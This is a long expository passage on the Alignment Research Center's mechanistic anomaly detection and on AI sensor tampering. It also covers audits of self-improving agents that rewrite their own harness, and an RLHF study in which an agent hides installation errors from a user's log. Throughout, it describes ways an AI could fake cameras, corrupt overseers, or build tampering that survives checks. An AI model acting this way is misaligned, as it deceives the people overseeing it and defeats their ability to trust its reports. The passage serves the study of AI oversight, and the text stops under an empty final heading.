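So ε has to be larger than the share of tampering and smaller than the share of any honest reason that the developers want to allow. That may be impossible if there are many honest reasons. In Christiano's extreme case, ε is one in a billion, but a billion equally important factors make the diamond look safe, so any one of them is small enough to leave out. If the diamond looks safe because of factor number 79,927,168, the rule can't distinguish that ordinary case from tampering. He considers this kind of false alarm mild and manageable. Developers could make ε smaller, which requires cleaner data, or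 ask the AI for plans that work for the usual reasons in roughly the usual proportions.

The rule also has to restrict how an explanation can leave things out. Christiano wants omissions to work something like dropping terms from a sum. Suppose an explanation could instead make exceptions for particular cases, such as "a safe diamond turns on both sensors, except on the afternoon of 3 June". It would still fit the clean set almost perfectly but wouldn't explain what happened that afternoon. Somebody could write such an exception for any new case, so the rule would flag them all.

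Christiano is more worried about a clever defence against a robber when no robber appeared in training. Such a defence never occurs in the clean set, so an explanation can leave it out however small ε is. This is the same problem as the wall, and he proposes the same remedy as Xu. The explanation has to cover 1 − ε of the agreement between two sensors on the clean set and also explain each sensor's reading in the new case. He thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but had mostly set it aside until he knew more about how explanations would work. People also disagree about whether it would work for stranger rescues, such as one by a swarm of nanobots.

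### What would count as an explanation

The lever example is easy because Xu supplied the list of causes. Nobody has such a list for a large neural network, which consists of billions of numbers, and it isn't clear what form the list should take. Christiano wrote in 2022 that "we don't yet have an adequate notion of 'explanation'."

Christiano wants a *mechanistic* explanation, one that starts from the model's numerical weights and the kind of inputs it receives, and shows how they produce the pattern. Pointing out that developers trained the model to match reality doesn't suffice to explain a correct forecast, because that is equally true when the model correctly forecasts a faked picture. For the sensor test, the explanation must also have parts that can be left out separately, and there must be a way to check whether those parts account for a single new case.

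A mathematical proof would be the most secure explanation, but he doesn't expect anyone to prove that a complex predictor will keep track of a diamond from one moment to the next. A verbal description would be too vague for an automatic test. The center has therefore looked for something in between, which it calls a *heuristic argument*.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a common habit of reasoning. If we know nothing about how two quantities X and Y are related, a sensible first guess is that they are independent, so that the average of their product is the product of their averages, or E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. In one example, 15 balls start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. Nobody could track every collision, but if we treat the balls as independent, each has almost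 exactly a 50% chance of being on either side after 20 seconds. The chance that most of them are on the left is therefore also 50%.

Pointing out a relationship can change such a guess. For the camera and the scale, the first guess is that both are on 25% of the time. If a heuristic argument points out that their covariance (a measure of how far they vary together) is 0.25, the estimate rises to 50%. In the paper's simplest method with this feature, an argument is a list of pairs whose covariances should be tracked, and every pair missing from the list counts as zero. This clarifies the odd step in the sensor test. An explanation can include the fact that each lever turns on a sensor but leave out the pair, and then it doesn't predict that both sensors will be on.

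However, leaving out pairs can produce impossible results. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that X and Z each have a covariance of 0.9 with Y. If the list omits the pair X and Z, the method estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as −1.2, even though a square can't be negative. X and Z both follow Y closely, so they must also be related to each other, but the method doesn't account for this. The paper lists six properties that a good method should have. According to the paper, no known method has all of them. It is also unclear what it means for two sensors to be correlated in a single case, so Xu reformulated the question as whether both are on.

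*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines explanations differently. It argues that neural networks already contain implicit explanations, which people can extract and understand. These explanations must be causal and falsifiable. Christiano's explanations wouldn't have to make sense to a person, as long as a computer could use them to check new cases.

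Researchers may be able to detect unusual mechanisms without describing them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accepts this but argues that they still need to know what counts as one mechanism within a network. Current methods can identify which internal features are active in a given case, but not which mechanisms are. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions as a practical substitute. These estimate how far the model's outputs on two inputs depend on the same parameters. If a new output has little such connection to any trusted example, it may come from a different mechanism.

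A cruder substitute is to record a model's internal activity on trusted examples and flag anything that looks different. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tried many versions of this. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. These methods are easier to test than heuristic arguments, but unusual internal activity doesn't necessarily mean a different mechanism, since a real wall might produce activity just as unusual as a faked reading does.

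The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the remaining work into defining explanations, finding them in real models, and checking whether a particular case fits one. It identifies finding them as the main technical risk, because there is no simple reason to expect it to be feasible. Another risk is that tampering and honest success use different mechanisms that no efficient method can tell apart. Christiano guessed, in an article for the Alignment Research Center, that there is perhaps a 20% chance of a true mathematical statement that rules this out.

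Xu told Filan that the most likely outcome was that none of it would work. The Alignment Research Center has since moved on to the more basic problem of predicting a network's behaviour from its weights. One of its researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is now mostly a low priority. Some colleagues remain optimistic, but the researcher couldn't say how it would work and doubted that anyone else there could.

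Christiano, who announced in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he was returning to lead the center, still believes that explanations would help developers define goals by the causes of good readings. He has spent little time on that use of explanations recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the bottleneck. He estimates that the center has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

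## An unfamiliar rescue and the half-finished plan

A wall is a new defence that changes little, since it stops the robber outside and the diamond sits on its pedestal much as it always has. Stranger rescues would disturb more of the usual chain of causes. David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, wrote a series of posts about his doubts after he left, beginning with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One doubt concerns a rescue that nobody would have thought to include in a clean set.

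### The diamond that fell back into place

In Matolcsi's case, the past examples contain no nanobots (microscopic machines). Then a robber builds a swarm of them that grabs the diamond. The AI builds its own swarm, which relies on new physics, and shoots down the robber's machines. The diamond falls back into place without having left the vault. The cameras correctly show a diamond, but Matolcsi asks whether it stayed there "for the usual reason".

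The answer depends on how much of the causal chain has to be normal. The last link is normal, because the cameras are picking up light from a real diamond. But Christiano's idea of a normal reason also rules out large disturbances, and here one moved the whole diamond and another brought it back. By that standard the rescue fails, as a perfect replica does. Developers could look only at the last link, but then the replica would pass too.

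Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that any boundary could separate sensor tampering from the battle of the nanobots. His colleagues at ARC agreed that a detector based only on past examples would raise some false alarms of this kind, but they disagreed about how many. He expected them constantly, whenever a robber turned up with a somewhat different type of drill. Others thought that if the AI was leaving the sensors alone, only much more outlandish events would set off the detector. Matolcsi wasn't sure this was a meaningful disagreement, because nobody had a working algorithm or knew what one might look like. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi listed false alarms among the objections that "loom largest" in their mind.

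The number of false alarms matters in practice. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan for mechanistic anomaly detection, notes that many inputs an AI receives in use will differ somewhat from those in training, and rejects any solution that flags a large share of the AI's behaviour. An owner who gets an alarm with every new drill will probably start approving plans without looking at them.

Existing detectors give Matolcsi's worry some support. The method in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* also detects images unlike those the model was trained on, which the paper presents as preliminary evidence that the method works for other kinds of anomaly. Sensitivity to novelty is useful for catching attacks, but a detector in the vault that had it would flag the nanobots. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* concludes that mechanistic anomaly detection may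 be good enough for low-stakes uses, but high-stakes uses will probably need advances in both detection and evaluation.

### Why a looser definition doesn't settle it

One way to reduce false alarms is to describe the AI's usual behaviour more abstractly, so that more new actions count as familiar. In his interview with Filan (2023), Xu described a meteor heading for Earth. People would want an AI to deflect the meteor by any means, however strange. Another AI might use the meteor as a distraction to start a rebellion. Both AIs would be doing something they had never done before.

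At a high enough level of abstraction, deflecting the meteor is more of the same problem-solving. Filan objected that by this standard, an AI that had always been waiting for a chance to take over would also be doing the same thing as before when it took that chance. Matolcsi similarly argues that an AI that wants power may behave well in training and attack later for the same reason, because each action was the most useful one for gaining power at the time. A narrow definition of "the usual reason" flags the nanobot rescue, while a broad one may miss the attack.

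Christiano thought the approach was worth pursuing even if it blocked some good plans. In his 2022 article for the Alignment Research Center, he argued that an AI barred from some new methods could still achieve superhuman results. It might even use plans that no person could understand, as long as the diamond appeared on camera by the usual mechanism. If the main worry is an AI that turns on its owners, it may be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people examine it. But if a robber's nanobots are already carrying off the diamond, people may not have time to examine the situation.

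### What half a plan would show

ARC's proposed remedy relies on a weakness of tampering. If someone fakes only some of the sensors, the readings may contradict each other. The overseer could therefore use the predictor to check what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only part of its plan. Nobody has to carry out the partial plan in the real vault.

Suppose a robber is coming and the vault has two cameras. An honest plan has two steps, charging the door's motor and telling the door to close, and the door shuts only if the AI does both. A faked plan also has two steps, playing old footage on camera A and on camera B.

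| Steps carried out | Diamond | Camera A shows | Camera B shows | Cameras agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stolen | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal | Yes |
| Charge the motor | Stolen | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal | Yes |
| Tell the door to close | Stolen | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal | Yes |
| Both honest steps | Safe | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |
| Fake camera A | Stolen | Diamond | Empty pedestal | No |
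| Fake camera B | Stolen | Empty pedestal | Diamond | No |
| Both faking steps | Stolen | Diamond | Diamond | Yes |

The two complete plans produce the same pictures. If one step is removed, the honest plan loses the diamond and both cameras show the loss, while the faked plan makes the cameras disagree. The overseer can reject any plan that makes the cameras disagree when some of its steps are left out.

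The nanobot rescue passes the test easily. If the AI doesn't build its swarm, or builds it and never launches it, the robber's machines steal the diamond and both cameras show an empty pedestal. The test compares the cameras with each other, so it doesn't matter that nobody has seen nanobots before or whether the rescue resembles anything in the clean set. This is its main advantage over a search for unusual mechanisms. Matolcsi considers the idea clever and possibly useful in some cases, and sees the common-cause test for two sensors as a forerunner of it.

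The overseer would reject a plan that combines all four steps, even though it keeps the diamond safe. The plan's steps form 16 subsets, six of which leave the door open and fake only one camera. The rejection seems reasonable, since the AI could have protected the diamond without touching the cameras.

### Finding the steps to remove

If the AI wrote its plans in English, the overseer could delete half the sentences and see how the forecast changed. But the proposal is for plans in an internal code that people can't read, and nobody knows how to pick out a step in such a code. Matolcsi expects that researchers could make crude deletions and sometimes catch a contradiction. A related technique, which some researchers call "getting the AI drunk", is to add noise to the AI's internal activity and watch for signs of tampering or deception. He thinks this is a very promising line of research.

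However, these experiments don't need ARC's theory of explanations. ARC hoped that a good explanation of the AI's behaviour would give a more principled way to divide up a plan, but as far as Matolcsi knows, nobody there had worked out how. He had the impression that the test was a clever idea added later, once ARC realised that its original method couldn't handle unfamiliar events.

A long plan also has far too many possible selections of steps to check. A plan with n steps has 2ⁿ selections, so one with 1,000 steps has about 10³⁰¹. Matolcsi raises this objection himself but isn't very worried about it, because he thinks some efficient search could probably find the revealing selections.

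A simple case supports him. Suppose the AI fakes each camera's feed with a separate series of steps, and every step is essential. Removing any one step for camera A then spoils the fake on A but leaves the fake on B intact, so the overseer needs to remove only one step at a time, which takes at most 1,000 trials.

But the AI's plan might include a backup for every step, so that removing one step changes nothing. The overseer would then have to remove steps in pairs, and a plan with 1,000 steps has 499,500 pairs. If every step had two backups, the overseer would have to remove three steps at a time, and there are about 166 million ways to choose them. If developers searched for plans that passed the test, they might well end up favouring plans with many backups. So there may be an efficient way to find careless tampering that still misses tampering the planner has selected to survive it.

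### Hiring someone else to do it

The test works less well if the AI doesn't tamper with the cameras itself. Suppose it finds a corrupt technician and pays him to fake both cameras. If it skips either step, the technician does nothing and both cameras show the theft, whereas completing both steps makes both cameras show a diamond. The cameras agree in every case, as they do for the honest plan with the door. Building a second AI to do the tampering would have the same effect.

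The proposed reply is to remove parts of the explanation for why the plan works and leave its actions unchanged. The explanation might include one statement that the technician will fake camera A and another that he will fake camera B. If either statement were removed, the predicted pictures would contradict each other.

Matolcsi never understood how this would work. An honest defence also depends on facts such as gravity being constant, and he does not know whether removing that fact would make the predicted pictures contradict each other. If it did, the test would flag honest plans too.

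The explanation may also lack separate statements to remove. Matolcsi would explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the shop has fairly competent employees whose job is to put it there, though he doesn't know where they buy the food or how they transport it. He calls this a *teleological explanation*, one that relies on someone having a goal and being good at achieving it, and he sees no other concise way to explain events in a world full of people and other agents. But "a competent technician wants both cameras to show a diamond" is a single statement. It fits a technician who fakes the cameras as well as one who guards the diamond, and removing it would affect both cameras at once.

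A researcher who had recently returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi in 2026. Under ARC's newer plan, an explanation would take as given facts about the outside world learned from data, and account for everything the model computes from them. This might answer the question about gravity, since constant gravity would be one of the given facts and nobody would try to remove it. But the technician's reliability is also a fact about the outside world. If the explanation takes that as given too, the overseer still can't distinguish faking one camera from faking the other.

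The researcher agreed with Matolcsi that even an AI with the right goals might fail to give them to the next AI it builds. ARC could only offer that AI the same techniques it offers human researchers. The researcher's answer clarifies that ARC doesn't promise to solve the problem for every later system, but it doesn't provide a way to detect tampering by a hired technician or a second AI.

### When the robber fakes the cameras

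An honest plan can also fail the test. Suppose the robber intends to steal the diamond and play old footage on both cameras to hide the theft. The AI responds by barring the door, guarding camera A and guarding camera B. All three steps are honest, and together they keep the diamond safe and the cameras accurate.

Suppose the overseer asks what would happen if the AI guarded only camera A. The robber would take the diamond and fake camera B, so A would show an empty pedestal and B would show a diamond. Guarding only B would reverse this. These are two of the eight possible selections of steps, and either is enough to make the overseer reject the plan.

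The overseer might try to fix this by asking about a robber who steals the diamond but leaves the cameras alone. The honest plan would then never make the cameras disagree, and a faked plan still would. But somebody would have to work out which of the robber's actions were tampering, and anyone who could do that could probably recognise tampering in the AI's own plan.

ARC acknowledged this weakness but had proposed no solution when Matolcsi wrote about it. He considered the weakness somewhat serious but was more concerned that nobody knew how to implement any part of the proposal.

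Christiano has since described another test that an unfamiliar rescue might pass. In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, he suggested estimating the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated what the AI had done. Investigators would find the diamond missing after ordinary tampering, but after the nanobot battle they would find it on its pedestal and have no reason to object, however strange the rescue had been.

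An AI might tamper so thoroughly that an investigation would find nothing. Christiano proposes asking what people would find if they shut down all the AI and investigated at the most damning moment. He thinks getting answers to such questions would achieve most of what people want but would still be "far from bulletproof". He writes that developers would at some point have to refer to the causes of the sensor readings, such as the presence of a diamond. He has some thoughts about why that should work but calls them "far from a complete story".

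## More reliable electronics and clearer-thinking overseers

The nanobot rescue changed how the diamond stayed in the vault but did not affect the cameras. Many useful AI actions would also change the cameras or the people watching them. In his interview with Xu, Filan imagined an AI that tries to make people happy and healthy while two people watch camera feeds to judge its success. The AI might keep them from falling ill, give them stimulants, make them better at noticing small problems, or help them talk to each other. Any of these could make their reports more accurate and more closely correlated. Filan wondered whether a detector that looks for unusual causes of good readings would flag all of these changes.

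He thought the worry might extend to almost any good thing an AI did, and mentioned more reliable electronics and better human thinking. An AI that improves the manufacture of computer chips also improves every camera that contains one. A cure for insomnia helps some overseers think more clearly. Nobody would call the cure tampering, but afterwards a good report is produced in a way not found in any past example.

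Xu's "for any reason" covers the wall and the nanobots because they come before the diamond in the chain of causes. A better camera and a screen playing old footage both come after the diamond, in the part of the chain that has to stay normal. The detector only has to ignore what is new in an unfamiliar rescue, but an upgrade changes the link from the diamond to the picture, so somebody has to judge whether the new link is at least as trustworthy as the old one.

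### From 41% to 49%

An invented example shows how a genuine upgrade can raise the readings. A project is going well half the time. Two overseers inspect it independently, and each is wrong 10% of the time, whether the project is going well or badly. If it is going well, both report "good" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). If it is going badly, both report "good" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). Overall, both report "good" in 41% of inspections (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01).

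The AI then arranges better lighting and a full night's sleep for the overseers, and each one's error rate falls to 1%. They now both report "good" in 49% of inspections (0.5 × 0.9801 + 0.5 × 0.0001), although the project is doing no better and nobody has deceived anyone.

Each overseer still reports "good" exactly half the time. The whole rise comes from the overseers agreeing more often, and the covariance between their reports increases from 0.16 to 0.24. This complicates the common-cause test, which examines why two sensors agree.

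As with the better detector in the cold store, a planner that picked plans by the share of joint "good" reports would choose this upgrade over doing nothing unless the state was rarely good, here less than about 5.5% of the time.

Helping the overseers talk to each other makes both more accurate if each points out what the other missed. But if one simply defers to the other, they always agree, and both report "good" in 50% of inspections, slightly more than after the real upgrade. Each is still wrong 10% of the time, now always in the same inspections as the other.

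| Change (per 1,000 inspections) | Both report "good" | Joint "good" reports that are false | Overseers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 410 | 5 | 180 |
| Both overseers improve | 490 | Fewer than 1 | 20 |
| Only one improves | 446 | Fewer than 1 | 108 |
| One defers to the other | 500 | 50 | 0 |
| One always reports "good" | 500 | 50 | 500 |
| Both always report "good" | 1,000 | 500 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the reports doesn't know how many are false. The number of disagreements between overseers is a clue, but it falls both when the overseers improve and when one of them stops thinking independently.

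### How the two tests would treat the upgrade

The common-cause test flags a case if an explanation of the clean set can account for each new reading separately but not for both together. The overseers agreed in the clean set because two tired people in poor light were looking at the same project, and they agree now because two rested people in good light are looking at it. Whether these count as the same explanation depends on how detailed the explanation is.

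If the explanation includes only the fact that a successful project leads both overseers to report "good", the upgrade passes. A more detailed explanation might include the lighting and the steps by which each overseer reaches a conclusion. Nothing in the clean set happened in exactly this way, so an explanation could include each overseer's improved judgement separately, leave out the two improvements working together, and still cover the clean set perfectly. The test would then flag the better lighting just as it flags levers 4 and 5.

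Xu didn't want to flag an AI that adds larger numbers by a familiar procedure, and a rested overseer may likewise be following the same procedure as a tired one. But this explains only part of the change. Even if the rested overseers make only mistakes they would also have made when tired, about 17% of their joint "good" reports would be ones they wouldn't both have given before, and the explanation for those has to include the upgrade.

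In his article for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano proposed looking for the earliest point where the causal histories of two sensors overlap, which in the vault is the diamond being safe. If both cameras get the same new video processor, their histories also overlap at the processor, because both pictures now depend on it as well as on the diamond. A processor that put a false picture on both screens would occupy the same place in the causal diagram as the upgrade.

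The half-finished-plan test, which rejects a plan if leaving out some steps makes the sensors disagree, works only with very reliable sensors. These overseers disagree in 18% of inspections before the AI does anything. A better version would reject a plan only if carrying out half of it made disagreement more common. This works well in this example because improving one overseer lowers the rate to 10.8%, while inducing one to always report "good" raises it to 50%.

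Comparing the overseers works less well if they make the same mistakes. Suppose both learned from a faulty manual and are wrong in the same 10% of inspections, so they never disagree. If the AI corrects nine-tenths of one overseer's mistakes, they will disagree in 9% of inspections. The half-finished upgrade then looks like half-finished tampering, because the overseers disagree where they used to make the same mistake. These may be the most valuable mistakes to correct, since comparing the overseers before the upgrade would not have revealed them.

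Upgrading only one camera may fail the common-cause test for the same reason as upgrading both, if the explanation is detailed enough to treat the new camera's link to the diamond as new. The half-finished-plan test is of little use here, since the plan may have only one step. But the overseer can still compare the new camera with the unchanged one. If they disagree, somebody can investigate before anyone changes the other camera.

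### Leaving the upgrades to people

Xu told Filan that he wasn't sure of the answer. As a baseline, he described a world in which the AI only protects people from threats such as meteors, harmful influences and other AIs, while people do the hard work of designing better sensors and learning to interpret them.

The AI could still supply things people can already point to. If an overseer sometimes had a strawberry in front of them during training, they could ask for another to appear for the normal reason that strawberries appear, and might reason better after eating it. Somebody who needed iron could ask for it in the same way. Asking for a better camera is harder. Xu thought a very clever person might find a way to ask, but it was unclear how the AI could fulfil the request, and he wasn't sure this was a problem.

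This baseline would give up many of the benefits that Filan had in mind. A strict ban on upgrades would also have to cover side effects, and nearly all medicines, schools and power grids have some effect on the people and instruments that judge the AI. Even the strawberry changes a sensor slightly, because it feeds the overseer. That is presumably acceptable because the clean set contains both hungry and well-fed overseers. But the clean set would have no example comparable to a drug that doubled the overseer's concentration, so what counts as an upgrade would depend partly on what happened to be in the set.

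People might also improve their instruments more slowly than the AI improves. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends a person the output of its camera and its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The person gets the same data as the drone but can't interpret the LiDAR's point clouds, so the drone may extract much more information about the shapes around it. Teaching the person to read the point clouds would be a sensor upgrade, even though no sensor is added. Xu's baseline would leave that teaching to other people, although the drone would be the obvious choice.

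Some developers already let AI change the instruments that judge it. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly rewrite their own *harness*, the software that runs a model and can also score it and record the results. Many of the changes are ordinary improvements. In one illustration of tampering, two lines among many harmless edits replace the measured accuracy with a perfect score before the program saves the result.

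Filan suggested a less restrictive rule, under which the sensors count as working for the usual reason if people chose the upgrades and keep the sensors running. But an AI could satisfy this rule by designing a rigged camera and persuading people to install it, because people can choose a camera without knowing how it works.

### One camera at a time

Xu's simplest answer was to make changes slowly. After each change, people would confirm that everything was still fine and retrain the AI, using the new set of sensors as the standard. He worried only about upgrading all the cameras at once, because there might then be nobody who understood them well enough to check.

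Filan asked whether the detector would flag the upgrade and people would go ahead anyway. Xu replied with an example in which the AI starts with five cameras and people add a sixth. By default, the AI would ignore the sixth when choosing its actions, because its idea of a safe diamond involves only the first five. To include the sixth, developers would need a new clean set in which the diamond was safe according to all six cameras, and they could label it using the first five. Filan took this to mean that some sensors always remain unaffected by a change. Xu thought it should work, but he hadn't thought it through and mostly considered it outside his current scope.

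His suggestion looks good if the old sensors make independent mistakes. If five overseers are each right 90% of the time, their majority verdict is right 99.1% of the time. A sixth overseer who is right 99% of the time will disagree with that majority in 1.8% of cases, compared with 10.7% for one who is no better than the first five. People could therefore recognise an overseer who was better than any they already had.

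The comparison can be misleading with only one old overseer, because the better newcomer would disagree with the old overseer in 10.8% of cases, while someone who copied all the old overseer's mistakes would never disagree. Using five overseers doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes.

A faked sixth camera could also pass if it merely combined pictures from the first five. Its pictures would always be consistent with theirs but give the owner no new information about the vault. A shared flaw in the replacements is perhaps more likely. Suppose people replace the cameras one at a time, and the software in every new model has the same weakness. Each replacement may match the old cameras on ordinary days, but after five replacements every camera has the weakness.

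Some upgrades leave no unchanged sensors for comparison. A software update may reach all the cameras at once, and cleaner air may improve the concentration of every overseer in a city. Developers could keep one camera on the old software, or give a new medicine to only half the overseers, as researchers do in a drug trial. Holding back upgrades would delay some of the benefits, and it isn't practical for changes such as cleaner air.

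Better instruments can at least help people label the new clean set. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, better tools could let developers check some facts they previously had to infer. But Friedl and colleagues think there will probably always be facts of interest that people can't observe directly.

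Even with correct labels, retraining could produce a human simulator. In his article for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano acknowledged that taking an AI offline to retrain it may not be enough when the stakes are high, because the shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe or people might be unable to judge the flagged case well enough to retrain on it.

### Fifty rounds of checking

Slow change requires many rounds of checking, and each round adds to the overall chance of a mistake. If each round has a 99% chance of being free of serious mistakes, the chance that all 50 rounds are free of them is about 61% (0.99⁵⁰). To raise that to 99%, each round would need to be about 99.98% reliable.

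This calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them later. If later checks catch earlier mistakes, people could do better than calculated. But each round relies partly on sensors that people approved in previous rounds, so one bad camera might lead them to approve another.

Wang and colleagues found that early tampering can last. They used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to audit the public records of several self-improving systems. In two of these, HyperAgents and DGM, the auditor found tampering from the first ten rounds that was still in place after 80 to 100 rounds. The best agents at the end of those runs had inherited an average of 5.2 cases of tampering in HyperAgents and 3.5 in DGM. Runs of 20 rounds or fewer accumulated little tampering, and some of their final agents had none.

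The counts are approximate because the auditor makes mistakes. On examples that Wang and colleagues had planted, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. The systems didn't follow Xu's procedure, in which people verify the results after each change and build a new clean set. The audit is therefore better evidence of what may happen without those checks than of how well those checks would work.

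### Telling an upgrade from a fake

People could allow more upgrades if they had a reliable way to recognise tampering. More accurate readings are the purpose of an upgrade, but they don't rule out tampering. If a project is going well 95% of the time, an overseer who always reports "good" is right 95% of the time, more often than an honest overseer who makes mistakes in 10% of inspections.

Somebody could test for tampering by checking whether a change makes the readings worse when the state is bad. In the example, the real upgrade cuts joint "good" reports on a failing project from 1% to 0.01%, while an overseer stuck on "good" makes them more common. The vault's owner could try the same test by removing the diamond for an hour. However, an AI that recognised the test might let the camera show the empty pedestal and play the film only when a real thief came. Some real upgrades would also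 fail the test. For example, a smoke alarm that no longer goes off for burnt toast is better than the old one, even if it reacts to a real fire exactly as before.

An AI could also combine a real improvement with tampering. Suppose it eliminates both overseers' existing errors but hides three failures from both of them in every 1,000 inspections. Each overseer's accuracy rises from 90% to 99.7%, and false joint "good" reports fall from five to three. The change passes both tests, but the old mistakes happened by chance, and the AI could now choose to hide the three failures that matter most.

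Another test is whether the AI made the change for its effect on the readings. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a way to remove that motive. In its example, a person stands on a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent would push the person into the river to take the short path. The proposed agent scores its plans as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes a longer route. It can still use the short path when nobody is in the way.

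Developers could apply this idea to sensors by scoring every plan as if the sensors had not changed. In the overseer example, they would calculate the share of joint "good" reports as if both overseers still made mistakes 10% of the time.

| Change | Joint "good" reports | Score with the overseers held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 41% |
| The project goes well 60% of the time instead of 50% | 49% | 49% |
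| Both overseers improve | 49% | 41% |
| One overseer always reports "good" | 50% | 41% |

The AI then gains by improving the project and has no reason to interfere with the overseers. Developers also don't need to decide which changes are upgrades. But the AI has no reason to make useful upgrades either, or to avoid damaging a sensor by accident. In one version of the path experiment, the agent sometimes took random actions. When it accidentally pushed the person into the river, it then took the short path. An AI that accidentally broke a camera might likewise use the broken camera in its later plans.

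An AI's motive can be a misleading basis for judging changes it has already made. The AI might clean a dirty lens because the camera isn't showing its good work, and the cleaning would still be a real improvement. Conversely, an AI that only wanted overseers to feel better might give them an anxiety treatment that makes them too relaxed to report problems. An agent's intent can also be hard to establish. *REALab* (2020), which introduced a simulated environment for studying how agents corrupt their own feedback, offers no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the feedback working. It recommends comparing both the corruption and the agent's performance with those of a baseline agent.

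Wang and colleagues judge a change by whether it breaks an obligation. They list seven obligations, including that a record must match the event it represents and that an action must stay within its permitted boundaries. An auditor should be able to tell whether a change breaks one by comparing the software before and after, without knowing what the agent intended or whether it benefited.

To test auditors, researchers planted pairs of edits in real records of self-improving systems. Both edits in a pair were in the same place and had the same apparent purpose, but only one broke an obligation. Claude Opus 5 classified 90.4% of the edits correctly. When the auditors had to find the tampering themselves, GPT 5.6 Sol found 86.7% of it and wrongly flagged 9.3% of the harmless edits. Auditors can therefore often distinguish tampering from a similar harmless change, at least in code and when the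 obligations are clear. But GPT 5.6 Sol had also written the planted edits, with instructions to break a particular obligation, so the experiment probably contained few borderline cases.

A rule can also give the wrong answer. One of the seven obligations is to keep protected files as they should be. If a protected test contains a mistake, an agent that corrects it without permission may break the rule while making the test more accurate. Another obligation requires a measurement to support the conclusion people draw from it. That would cover every faked camera, but deciding whether a new camera meets this requirement is as hard as the original problem.

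Overseers could instead ask whether they would endorse the change if they fully understood it. This test may come closest to what people mean by an honest upgrade, since most would accept better glasses and refuse a pair that showed them a film. But an inspector who insists their eyesight is fine might refuse the glasses too. And overseers might approve the upgrade that hides three failures if they heard only that it would raise their accuracy to 99.7%.

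A complete explanation of the change might be too complicated for the overseers to follow. The AI could first help them think more clearly, but they would have to approve that upgrade too. They would also need the AI to explain the change honestly, and an AI that reliably did so could tell them whether the diamond was still there. The test is most useful for changes that people can understand without the AI's help.

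The Alignment Research Center has done little recent work on what to align an AI to. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes this as the most neglected part of the center's agenda. The researcher writes that the AI should make the world better according to the user's eventual judgement, without influencing the user into judging it favourably, and calls this distinction a real technical problem. The researcher suspects that the center's tools, if they work at all, could train an AI either to improve the world or to influence the user's judgement, but expects that it will be years before anyone can test how.

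## When the sensor is a person's judgement

A rested overseer sees the same project more clearly. But an AI can also win approval by controlling what a person sees, what they conclude from it, or what they want, and it can do this without changing their eyesight or concentration. Some of these changes are welcome, as when a good teacher changes how pupils judge things.

Developers already use approval as a training target. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and developers train a second model to predict which output people will prefer. They then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This works as intended only if people prefer the outputs that are better.

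### An error message that nobody sees

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what behaviour RLHF selects when people see only part of what happened. In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics card drivers on a user's computer and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for general computing. The user judges the work by reading a log, and the agent can add a short command that keeps error messages out of it. If CUDA then fails to install, the log mentions only the drivers, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them.

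The user values the drivers at 1 point and a working CUDA at 10 more, and deducts 5 if CUDA fails. Lang and colleagues leave the other numbers open. Suppose that CUDA works half the time, and that the user would deduct another 3 points for a hidden failure if they knew about it. A hidden failure is then worth −7 (1 − 5 − 3). If the user thinks a log mentioning only the drivers has a 25% chance of hiding a failure, they will value that log at −1 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × −7).

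| What the agent does | True average score | Apparent score if the user is 25% suspicious | Apparent score if the user is 75% suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1 | −1 | −5 |
| Tries CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 2 | 5 | 3 |

If the user thinks there is a 25% chance that a log mentioning only the drivers hides a failed CUDA installation, RLHF selects the agent that hides errors. This agent always tries to install CUDA, so every such log hides a failure and the user should be 100% suspicious. With these numbers, RLHF stops favouring the agent that hides errors once the user's suspicion passes 62.5%. Lang and colleagues trained agents on feedback from a simulated user, and the agents switched behaviour at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

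The paper calls this *deceptive inflation*. The *overestimation error* is how far the apparent score is above the true score, and the *underestimation error* is how far it is below. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) shows deceptive inflation relative to another if its average overestimation error and its apparent score are both higher. As with other sensor tampering, the agent does not have to intend it.

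### Why suspicion is not a cure

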